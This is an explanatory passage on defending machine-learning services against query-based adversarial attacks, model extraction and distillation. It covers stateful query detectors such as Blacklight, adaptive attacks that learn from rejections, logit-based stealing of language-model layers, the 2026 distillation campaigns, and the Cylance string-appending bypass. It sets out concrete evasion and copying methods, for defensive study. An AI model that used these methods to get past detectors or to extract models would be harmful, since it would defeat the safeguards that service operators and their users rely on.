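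These two numbers differ mainly because NES made 325,200 queries and Boundary made 14,720. Both triggered about one detection per 51 queries, the most the design allows, so the gap is little evidence of how well the detector recognises each attack. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which used the same detector against people hijacking a model for a task of their own, gives the general rule. With *k* neighbours, *Q* queries can trigger at most ⌊*Q*/(*k* + 1)⌋ detections, because the history has to fill up again after each one. RayS, with 328 queries, could therefore trigger at most six.

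Feng and colleagues later confirmed that shorter attacks need few accounts. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed an average of two accounts to get past this detector, and SurFree, a label-only random search, needed three. NES needed 18, but it could use the model's scores in that test, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 6,377. The detector's value therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, and even a difficult process may not deter an attacker who needs only two.

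### Disguising the queries

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the queries look unrelated. In query blinding, which Chen and colleagues introduced to test their own defence, the attacker alters each picture before sending it, in a way that probably won't change the model's answer. For example, the attacker might brighten one version of the gun advertisement and darken the next. The detector still flags the series if the alterations are too small, but with overly large ones the attacker learns little about the original pictures from the answers.

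| Attack | Success rate (percent) | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, unmodified | 100 | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary, unmodified | 100 | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, brightness changes | 55 | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, learned alterations | 76 | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary, brightness changes | 2 | 24,100 | 473 |
| Surrogate trained on scattered queries | 14 | 8,192 | 82 |

Changing the brightness did almost nothing to disguise the NES attack, which still triggered a detection every 51 queries. It seems to help a great deal because the researchers also cut the number of copies NES sends for each score estimate from 50 to 2, which alone would reduce 325,200 queries to about 13,000. Only the learned alterations made the attack much harder to detect. For these, the attacker trained a second neural network to produce versions of a picture that differ as much as possible but keep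 the same label. This reduced detections to one per 138 queries. When the researchers replaced the encoder with plain pixel distances, the same attack triggered only 12 detections instead of 97, so the encoder forced the attacker to use about eight times as many accounts.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time or money the 97 detections would add for an attacker who has a single account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger one. If the store keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for it to empty each time, which takes 9,700 hours in total, or more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can flush it with random pictures each time. That takes about 970,000 queries in total, or roughly $1,500 at the prices of the time, compared with $20 without the detector. Even a customer sending 1,800 pictures a minute would fill only 5.5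 gigabytes in 100 hours, because the store holds 256 numbers per picture instead of the picture itself.

The detector misses attacks prepared offline, and it also can't stop an attacker who only needs the model to make any mistake. The model in these tests was 92 percent accurate, so an attacker could expect to find a wrong answer after trying about 13 unrelated pictures. For example, a gun seller can photograph the same pistol on a table, in a hand and on a car seat. None of these pictures is a near-copy of another, and the model may miss the gun in one of them.

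### A shared store of fingerprints

If each account's queries are stored separately, an attacker can get a clean history by opening another account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead puts every user's queries in one store. If the gun seller splits the search between two accounts, the pictures still collide.

A shared store holds every user's pictures, so it has to work much faster. Comparing one ImageNet photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead computes a compact fingerprint of each picture, without machine learning. It fingerprints a CIFAR-10 picture as follows.

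1. It sorts each pixel value, from 0 to 255, into a band 50 wide. Values of 103 and 108 then count as the same.
2. It lays the 3,072 values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It combines each run with a secret value and applies a hash function, which turns data into a number that looks random. The same run always gives the same number, but nobody can feasibly work back from the number to the run.
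4. It keeps the top 50 numbers as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than half of these numbers match those of any one stored picture.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, and affects none if the value stays in its band. Near-copies therefore share most of their fingerprint. Without the secret value, the attacker can't work out which 50 numbers the software will keep. Looking up a number takes about the same time however many pictures are stored.

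Blacklight rejects colliding queries but does not ban the account that sent them. Li and colleagues argue that a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken rejection, and that an attacker with many accounts can switch to another. They also considered sending misleading answers, but this would take more computation and might accidentally give the attacker a correct one.

Rejection only works if the software catches most of an attack's queries, since the attacker can use the answers to the rest. Li and colleagues report that their detector caught more than 90 percent of the queries in every attack except Boundary, where it caught 62 to 64 percent on two of the image datasets. It usually detected an attack within the first six queries, and no attack succeeded. When they ran Chen's detector for comparison, it caught less than 2 percent of the queries because its design lets it flag only one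 in 51, and attackers who kept opening accounts succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time.

The operator empties Blacklight's store about once a day to save space and change the secret value. An attacker could send a few queries, wait for the store to empty and continue, but Feng and colleagues cite an estimate by Li and colleagues that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years this way. Sharing the store weakens privacy, because a rejection can reveal that somebody else has sent a similar picture.

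PIHA, published in 2023, also has a shared store and rejects collisions, but computes its fingerprint differently. It blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, sums the hue over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours.

### Learning from the rejections

Rejections help an attacker because each one reveals that the latest picture was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues designed an attack strategy, OARS, that uses this information. The attacker first uses rejections to estimate how different two pictures must be for the service to accept both. The attacker then runs an ordinary black-box search with its steps spaced that far apart, and replaces any query the service still rejects. The attacker does not need to know which detector the service uses.

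The table shows results against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, with 100 pictures per attack. The first three numeric columns give success rates in percent for increasingly capable attackers, and the last column covers only the successful attacks from the third.

| Search | Stops at the first rejection | Replaces rejected queries | Also learns the spacing | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1,540 |
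| Square | 0 | 0 | 93 | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 0 | 82 | 1,615 |
| SurFree | 0 | 79 | 81 | 145 |
| Boundary | 0 | 7 | 98 | 3,302 |

The first column is a poor measure of a real attacker, who has no reason to stop after one rejection that carries no penalty. The second column is a fairer starting point, and NES still scored zero there. Continuing after rejections was enough for SurFree to succeed, but the other searches worked well only once the attacker had learned the spacing.

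Larger pictures were harder for some attacks. On ImageNet, NES still succeeded every time, using an average of 10,551 queries, but HopSkipJump succeeded only half the time and needed 27,620. PIHA did no better than Blacklight overall, because at least one attack succeeded 99 percent of the time or more on each of the three picture collections.

The attacks remained cheap. NES needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence, so Blacklight added about 640. At $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest added cost was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

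Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. They loosened its definition of a match, so pictures had to differ more to avoid a collision. This raised false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 percent on about a million ordinary pictures, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. Against two other kinds of fingerprint, NES succeeded 99 and 96 percent of the time. Square succeeded 95 percent of the time against Blacklight and PIHA running together, because the attacker treats the pair as one stricter detector.

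A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but an attacker might recognise these from the pattern of answers. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone who sends the same picture twice would get a random label the second time, so an unaltered picture could pass the check by luck.

The query that triggers an account closure is easier to hide than one that triggers a rejection, because the closure can come later. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at preset query counts, each 10 percent higher than the last. An attacker who loses an account then can't tell which query was responsible, and the delay allows at most 10 percent more queries before the closure. Blacklight has to decide whether to reject each query before answering it, so it reveals its decision every time. The photo service could make attackers pay more for this information by charging extra tokens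 for each collision, as it might for blocked uploads, but honest members would then pay for false alarms too.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Loosening the definition of a match catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, starting with a simplified case.

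Suppose a query is a single number. Honest queries cluster around whole numbers, and the detector flags a query if it rounds to the same whole number as an earlier one. An attacker takes an honest query and adds random noise with standard deviation *β*. If *F* is the false-alarm rate and *D* the share of attack queries the detector catches, then

*D* ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/*β*)) × (1 − *F*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The first bracket is the chance that the noise is larger than half a unit, enough to push a query from the centre of its rounding interval into another. With *F* = 0.1 percent and *β* = 0.5, the detector can catch at most 68 percent of attack queries. If the attacker doubles the noise, the ceiling falls to 38 percent, and accepting 10 percent false alarms would raise it only to 44.

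For real pictures and general features, the bound is

*D* ≤ probability that the noise is shorter than (*K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ) × *M*/(1 − *F*)

Here *M* is the average distance between two honest queries, and *K*ᵤ and *K*ₗ are the most and the least that the features can stretch distances between pictures. If the detector treated pictures much further apart than *M* as matches, it would flag too many honest pairs. The false-alarm rate therefore limits the threshold, which limits how much noise the detector can catch.

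This bound is too loose for choosing a threshold. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ImageNet pictures. Noise that small almost always falls within the limit, so the bound allows a detection rate close to 100 percent, far above what a real detector may achieve. The bound is mainly useful for showing what matters, such as how varied honest users' pictures are. A service that receives holiday photos has more room for error than one that receives passport photos.

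In the same study, Hooda and colleagues tested the fingerprints from Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million ordinary pictures from each of two collections. In every setting, catching more attack queries meant more false alarms, and noisier queries made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both fingerprints performed poorly once the standard deviation of the noise passed 0.01 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

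The noise also makes the attack less efficient. When the attacker's test pictures are widely spread, the model's answers give a poorer estimate of the gradient, so each step does less to fool the model. A detector can therefore slow an attack even when it misses most of the queries. The results of OARS suggest that attacks can often succeed despite this.

### A thousand alarms a day

If the photo service receives a million legitimate uploads a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces 1,000 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take 33 hours of staff time every day.

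Most alarms may also be false. Suppose attackers send a further 500 queries a day and the detector catches 95 percent of them. Staff then see 475 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in three is real. If attackers send only 50 queries, about one in 20 is real. Staff who see 19 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all, much as Maya might approve payments without reading them.

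The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds. If the service rejects the upload, the member can try another picture. If it closes the account, a member who uploads three pictures a day has about a 67 percent chance of losing the account within a year, assuming each upload independently has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

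False alarms would fall unevenly across users. Researchers usually estimate the rate from collections of unrelated photographs, but a sports photographer may upload 60 frames of the same jump, and a shop may photograph 200 shoes on the same white background. Their accounts could trigger alarms constantly while most members never trigger one. An operator could identify these users with a silent trial, like the one it might run for a query cap, before the detector starts rejecting their pictures.

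The operator can also save staff time by grouping alarms. A real search produces dozens of collisions around one picture, so staff could review a group only once it has, say, ten collisions, and see all its pictures together. They would quickly recognise the shoes. But Square Attack can finish in a handful of queries, and the software would never send such a small group for review.

### Checking the order of the scores

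A security camera pointed at an empty car park produces almost identical pictures all day, and a detector that relies on similarity alone can't distinguish them from an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check that uses the model's scores.

An attacker chooses each picture based partly on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. The model's confidence in "gun advertisement" might fall from 0.95 to 0.94, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.89 over successive queries. For the car park, it might vary around one value with no pattern. The check uses the order of the queries, not the time between them. The operator can run it even if users see only labels, because the software around the model has the scores.

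Their detector works in two phases. The first collects groups of similar pictures, using fingerprints like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and extra randomness, so that an attacker has more trouble learning the spacing. It deliberately flags too much. Once a group has at least 15 pictures, the second phase applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. For *n* scores it computes

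*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × Σ *r*ⱼ²/(*n* − *j*)

where *r*ⱼ is the correlation between scores *j* places apart and the sum runs over the chosen values of *j*. The detector flags the group if a value of *Q* this large would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time in a series without such dependence.

Lee and colleagues tested five attacks. They mixed the first 50 queries of each search with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The rates below are averages over the five attacks.

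| Detector | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet: detected | ImageNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, retuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The claimed detection rate of 1.00 and false-positive rate of at most 0.06 are much better than Blacklight's results on the same mixture, but the 0.06 is an average, and the rate reached 0.09 in the test with the Boundary Attack. The paper defines the false-positive rate in two ways, as the share of honest queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are honest. The reported rates seem to use the first definition, because under the second the detection and false-positive rates would have to add up to 1. On that reading, a million honest uploads a day would produce 60,000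 false alarms at a rate of 6 percent. The photo service would probably get fewer, because camera stills made up over a quarter of the honest pictures in the test.

The researchers shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would remove any drift in their scores and make the detector less likely to flag them. They partly addressed this in a second test, where the detector flagged none of the 100 series of successive stills from each collection. But scores could drift without an attack, such as when a camera watches the sun set or a lorry slowly reverse into view.

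The tests against an adaptive attacker are weaker. Lee and colleagues ran OARS with two searches, HopSkipJump and Boundary, on 20 pictures from each collection, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. With 20 pictures, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent. A greater concern is that the same two attacks also failed every time against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82 and 98 percent. The models and settings differed, but Lee and colleagues' attacks may also have been weaker. They did not try OARS with NES or Square, which had done so well against Blacklight.

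These tests covered only the first phase. The detector raises an alarm only when both phases detect an attack, so an attacker needs to evade just one of them. Nobody in the study tried to disguise the order of the scores. HopSkipJump sends many of its queries in batches that can go in any order, so hiding the drift may not be difficult. A short attack could also finish before the detector has enough evidence. The detector needed 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, and Square Attack often needs fewer to succeed.

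### From pictures to text

Stateful detection can also work on text, though the evidence is thinner. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. The attack, TextFooler, removes one word at a time to find which words matter most, then replaces those with synonyms until the model changes its answer. Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100 percent to zero on 100 reviews. The researchers then adapted the attack to learn from rejections and to insert and remove words and spaces so that its queries were less similar. The adapted attack succeeded 78 percent of the time, but it changed 20 percent of the words on average, which a reader might well notice. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

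Attacks spread over many queries are harder to recognise in a chat assistant than in a review classifier. Honest users often reword and resend a request when the first answer disappoints them. A company may send the same page of instructions with each of 10,000 invoices, and software that compares whole messages would treat them all as near-copies. An attacker can also express one request in entirely different words. An encoder that compares meaning could catch this, but if the queries of all users were stored together, it would also flag thousands of people asking about the same news story.

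To catch attackers who practise on their own inboxes, the supplier of Maya's assistant could store features of only those emails that led the assistant to request a payment or another action that the fixed rules then blocked. Most customers would rarely have two such emails that resembled each other, so ten similar ones in one inbox would justify a closer look. This check would still miss an attacker who rewrites each email from scratch, and it would flag an honest customer who tests the assistant before trusting it with a bank account.

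## Stopping users from copying the model or multiplying accounts

Stateful detection relies on a record of past queries, and users can keep one too. A gun seller who saves every picture uploaded to the photo service, along with the service's answer, has labelled examples that can be used to train a surrogate model. Security researchers call this model extraction. Developers of language models more often call it distillation, a word that also covers the ordinary practice of training a small, cheap model on the outputs of one's own larger one.

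### From recorded answers to a copy

The gun seller might proceed as follows.

1. Collect 10,000 varied photographs, some of them showing guns, and upload them from several accounts.
2. Record whether the service publishes or blocks each one.
3. Train a neural network on 9,000 of these pairs until it gives the same answers.
4. Compare the network with the service's answers on the other 1,000.
5. Run the gradient attack on the network and upload the finished picture.

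Only the first and last steps involve the service, so its query limit doesn't affect the search for a picture that works. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) also describes model theft as a path to attacks that would otherwise need white-box access.

Copying the model takes 10,000 queries, which is inefficient for a single picture because RayS needs only a few hundred. But the seller makes those queries once and can use the copy for every later advertisement. The uploaded pictures are also unrelated to one another, so a detector that looks for near-copies finds little.

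The copy may be too crude for preparing attacks. In tests by Steven Chen and colleagues, only 14 percent of the attacks prepared on such a copy worked. A copy that agrees with the service on 95 percent of ordinary photographs may still disagree with it on the altered pictures that an attack produces.

### Scores that give the model away

Exact scores can make training unnecessary. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reported attacks on two companies that rented out models, BigML and Amazon. One of its methods treats the model as a set of equations to solve. Suppose a spam filter counts certain words in an email, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, gives each word a weight *w*, and turns the total into a score *s* between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic formula. Then

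ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *b* is a constant. A blank email that scores 0.119 gives *b* = −2. An email containing only "prize" scores 0.5, so that word's weight is 2, and one containing only "invoice" scores 0.047, so its weight is −1. If the filter weighs 1,000 words, 1,001 emails reveal the whole model. The spammer can then calculate, without sending anything, that adding "invoice" three times to the "prize" email will cut its score from 0.5 to 0.047.

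The study also found a way to trace the branches of decision trees, which are models that apply a series of simple tests. It described restricting what the service reveals as the most obvious countermeasure, but found that an attacker who sees only labels can still train a less accurate but potentially harmful copy.

Proofpoint, a company that filters business email, accidentally exposed its model's scores by including them in email headers, the lines of technical information attached to each message. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's list of known vulnerabilities, anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the model and use it to write malicious emails that score well.

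Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could see the scores. If someone emailed a nonexistent address at a customer's company, the filter scored the message and passed it on, and the customer's mail server might then return it with the score in the headers. The sender needed no account, so a limit on queries per account would not have applied.

Proofpoint rated the problem as low severity. It pointed out that the copied score did not directly decide what to block, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a second spam engine that adapted to each recipient. These are sensible obstacles, but the company gave no test results to show they would stop an attack. Frequent updates make a copy less accurate only if they change the scoring it imitates, and a new rule against one spam campaign might not change the weight of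 "invoice". Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent addresses earlier. It also let them leave the scores out of the headers, which it said would not make the product less effective.

Much larger models have also leaked information through their scores. A language model's final step multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The tens of thousands of scores therefore depend on only *h* numbers. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can find *h* by counting how many sets are independent of one another, and can work out the matrix except for the choice of coordinates.

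Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this matrix from OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20, and found that *h* was 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact *h* of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that its matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. One layer is far from a working copy, but the attack showed that outsiders could read exact internal details of a commercial model through its normal interface. Many providers have since restricted access to token scores because of such risks, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

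### The copying campaigns of 2026

Someone can copy a language model's abilities using only the text it produces, without obtaining its exact parameters. In 2026 several American companies said that competitors were collecting their models' output on a huge scale. The figures below are the companies' own claims.

| Company and month | Accused | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
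| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Google, February | Not named | Over 100,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company found the campaigns by looking across accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Many accounts belonged to resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic responded by adding detection software,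 sharing technical evidence with other companies, and tightening verification for the kinds of account resellers had used most.

Fox News asked the three laboratories for comment for its article *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* but had received no reply by publication. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the company couldn't precisely measure how much the copying had improved the laboratories' models, though he called the gains substantial.

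Google said its systems recognised in real time an attempt to make Gemini write out its reasoning in languages other than English, and that they protected the reasoning. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported that Google attributed attempts of this kind during 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state-backed hackers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions. Libon and colleagues add that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of hiding the origin of its queries behind other companies' routing services.

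In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the general accusation when they published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six Chinese companies and described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". Some of the details may be unreliable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out.

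Anthropic's report that month, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered cases up to August. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Alibaba, whose alleged campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their customers' live conversations to Claude and training on the replies. This kind of copying is harder to recognise from the content of the questions, because real people wrote them. It also meant Claude received sensitive information from people who thought they were using another company's chatbot.

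The next claim was about a defence. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, the company said early evidence suggested that copiers were harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a narrower measure, that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning, the working that the model writes out before it answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the methods:

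- controls on moving reasoning data between accounts
- a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning
- bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, aimed at persistent abusers

Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away substantial revenue.

The drop may well be real, but Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises. If a campaign learned to avoid the classifier, the count would fall just as if Anthropic had blocked the campaign. Copiers can also still train on Claude's final answers.

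### Answers that spoil the copy

Researchers have tried to make a model's answers poor training material while keeping them useful to readers. One method, antidistillation sampling, makes a language model favour tokens that would probably harm a "student" model trained on its text. It estimates the harm using a small model that stands in for the student. A stronger setting harms the student more but also makes the original model, the "teacher", less accurate.

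The method's inventors reported that it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by about 20 percent. They assumed a copier who asked each question once and trained on every answer. Libon and colleagues tested a more active copier on the same 5,231 school mathematics problems with the same models. The altered answers often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries. The copier then asked again after wrong answers, using twice as many queries as there were problems. At the three mildest of the five settings tested, the student now did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers.

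A provider could object that a real copier would not get so many queries. Libon and colleagues answer by deriving the number from the defence itself. Worse answers make honest users try again, so a copier should get at least as many tries per question as an honest user needs. For *D* different questions, this "matched-utility budget" is

*Q* = *D* × average number of tries an honest user needs for a correct answer.

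Suppose the degraded service always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 40 percent of the time on each try. A single try succeeds 70 percent of the time overall, and an honest user needs an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 tries per problem. The evaluation should then allow the copier 1.75 × 5,231, or about 9,150 queries. If the provider strengthens the defence, honest users need more tries and the copier's budget grows too.

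Libon and colleagues estimated that with this budget the student would recover nearly all its accuracy at the stronger settings, where the defence harms honest users most. They based the estimate on their other measurements and did not run a separate experiment. They also left out problems that the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts, so the budget is smaller than it should be.

The argument is strongest for questions whose answers are easy to check. A copier collecting legal advice can't easily tell which replies to request again, and an honest user may not notice a bad one, so neither would retry as often. The budget also sets only the number of tries per question, so a provider can still cap the total number of questions if it can stop the copier from opening more accounts.

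Small features of the interface also matter. When the copier could supply the first word of each answer, here "First", the student gained about another five percentage points. DeepSeek offers this feature, and Anthropic removed it from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected copiers. Honest users would then rarely need extra tries, so the reasoning behind the matched-utility budget would no longer apply in the same way. But this approach depends on suspecting the right people. A customer who is wrongly suspected may never find out that their answers were made worse, and so may not complain as a photo-service member can when a picture is blocked. Copiers might find out sooner, since the agencies say copiers already run quality checks to spot such countermeasures.

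### The price of another account

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person runs while posing as separate users. The service's operator can make each account more expensive to open, or can look for signs that one person runs several of them.

| Measure | How an attacker gets round it | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Stolen or prepaid cards | People without a card |
| Phone number | Rented numbers | People who share a phone or want to stay anonymous |
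| Identity document | Forgeries, or paying people to sign up | People without papers, and everyone if the records leak |
| Device check | A shelf of cheap phones | People with old or shared devices |
| Linking by behaviour | Separate addresses and cards, and varied traffic | People who share a network or work alike |

If an account costs *c* to open and makes *L* queries before the operator closes it, each query costs the attacker an extra *c*/*L*. If each account lasts for 100 queries, the gun seller needs 100 accounts to make 10,000 queries. These would cost $200 at $2 each, or $2,000 if an identity check raised the price to $20. The higher price might well deter the seller, but it may do little to deter a company. At $20 each, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $480,000, less than a tenth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek publicly gave as its training cost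 and that the US agencies consider misleadingly low.

Linking accounts reduces *L* instead. Suppose ten accounts share a card, and the software closes the first after 100 queries. If it can then use the link to close the other nine after ten queries each, the group makes 190 queries instead of 1,000. The attacker pays about five times as much per query, and honest users don't have to show a passport.

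Sign-up checks also verify only the person who opens the account. A reseller can pass every check and then sell access to anyone, and the US agencies say that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys, which would cause a payment check to identify the wrong person. Usage patterns can reveal that an account has passed to someone else. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer should need. A start-up could show both signs on its launch day, so they are better grounds for questioning the customer than for closing the account.

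### What honest users give up

Linking accounts requires collecting and comparing information about every user, including those who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that such metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A provider could use the same kind of data to identify a journalist or dissident who signed up under a false name for good reason. Anthropic also shares technical signs of copying with other AI companies and cloud providers, so a mistake by one company could lead several services to suspect the same innocent customer.

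Identity checks would require the photo service either to protect passport scans, which are worth more to thieves than its photographs, or to pay a specialist firm to check the documents and store only the results itself. Some honest people would be unable to pass the checks or would refuse to try. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, groups that include many people with little money and few official papers.

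Even a good classifier makes mistakes. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to individual requests, a business sending 50,000 a day could have up to 50 wrongly blocked, and it should be able to get a refund for any it was charged for.

Giving customers different limits also spares most of them these checks. The photo service could ask for only an email address from members who upload up to 20 pictures a day, and for more proof from those who want to upload more. If it also accepted a year of ordinary pictures as proof, an attacker could imitate that history, but would have to start a year early and keep every account active until then.

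## Finding security flaws in the safeguards' own code

The photo service now has a caption search, an upload counter, a store of fingerprints and several tiers of account. Each of these programs handles something that members send, so each enlarges the service's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can send something to a system or learn something from it. If the upload counter has a bug, a gun seller needs only one account, rather than 25, to get past a limit on blocked uploads.

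### Listing the components

An operator can look for such bugs methodically.

1. Follow one upload through the code, from the file's arrival to the published picture, and write down every component that reads, changes, routes, counts or exempts it.
2. Repeat this for every other way a picture can reach the site, such as profile photos, edits to old posts and imports from another website.
3. Note each component's version, what it can access and who can change its settings.
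4. Ask what an attacker could do by controlling the component, and then by skipping it or making it crash.
5. Compare what neighbouring components receive. If the model judges one version of a picture and members see another, work out how different an attacker could make the two.

Suppose the operator has also exempted 40 museums from the gun check, after complaints about antique pistols. Part of the list might look like this:

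| Component | Role | If an attacker controls it | If an attacker skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload counter | Counts | Can use up another member's allowance | Can send unlimited queries |
| Decoder and shrinking code | Reads and changes | Chooses what the model sees | Can publish a file the model never judged |
| Thresholds and rules | Route | Can make every picture "allowed" | Avoids the human reviewers |
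| Fingerprint store | Counts | Can get honest members' pictures rejected | Can send near-copies unnoticed |
| Museum list | Exempts | Can publish any gun advertisement | Gains nothing |

The museum list is easy to overlook because it doesn't check anything, but anyone who steals one of the 40 museum passwords can advertise guns freely. The operator could reduce this risk by running the model on museum pictures too and sending any it labels "banned" to a reviewer.

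The fourth step should also find routing mistakes, such as an empty cut-out that a second model scores as harmless or a mislabelled attachment that never reaches Gmail's PDF scanner.

### Exemptions and a video game

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product in which a neural network scores program files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two security researchers reverse-engineered it. Ordinary code first converted each file into 7,000 features, many based on strings, the readable text inside a file. After the model had scored the file, another mechanism compared it with a few dozen known families of programs and could override the score. Skylight suspected that Cylance's engineers had added this mechanism in a hurry to correct the model's mistakes.

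Skylight thought an attacker had little chance of disguising malware as an exempt program, because the comparison used thousands of features and some were very hard to change. But the entries in the list were named, and one was an online game, which Skylight later identified as *Rocket League*. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the model after exempting the game, and that the model might therefore favour the game's strings. They appended those strings to Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The modified program still ran, and its score rose from −852 to 999.

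Skylight then cut the additions to 60 kilobytes of strings that the model recognised. Adding these several times made 88.54 percent of 384 malicious files pass as harmless. The research was easier because the product's detailed log showed the scores. The researchers could also call the product's scoring code from a small program of their own, so they could test as many files as they liked without contacting Cylance.

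The guess about retraining may be wrong. Skylight later reported that strings from many other games, including *Fortnite*, worked just as well, so the model may simply have learned that games are harmless. Either way, the exemption list clearly showed the researchers where to look.

*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, covers versions before 21 July 2019. It gives a reported success rate of about 85 percent and Cylance's own figure of 50 percent, and notes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. It mentions no attacks by criminals.

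BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and described three changes. The code that extracts features would check for tampering, the model would detect when certain features carried too much weight, and the features easiest to manipulate would be removed. Cylance sent out the fix automatically. CERT expected it to stop the published strings from working but thought attackers could almost certainly use the remaining features to find others.

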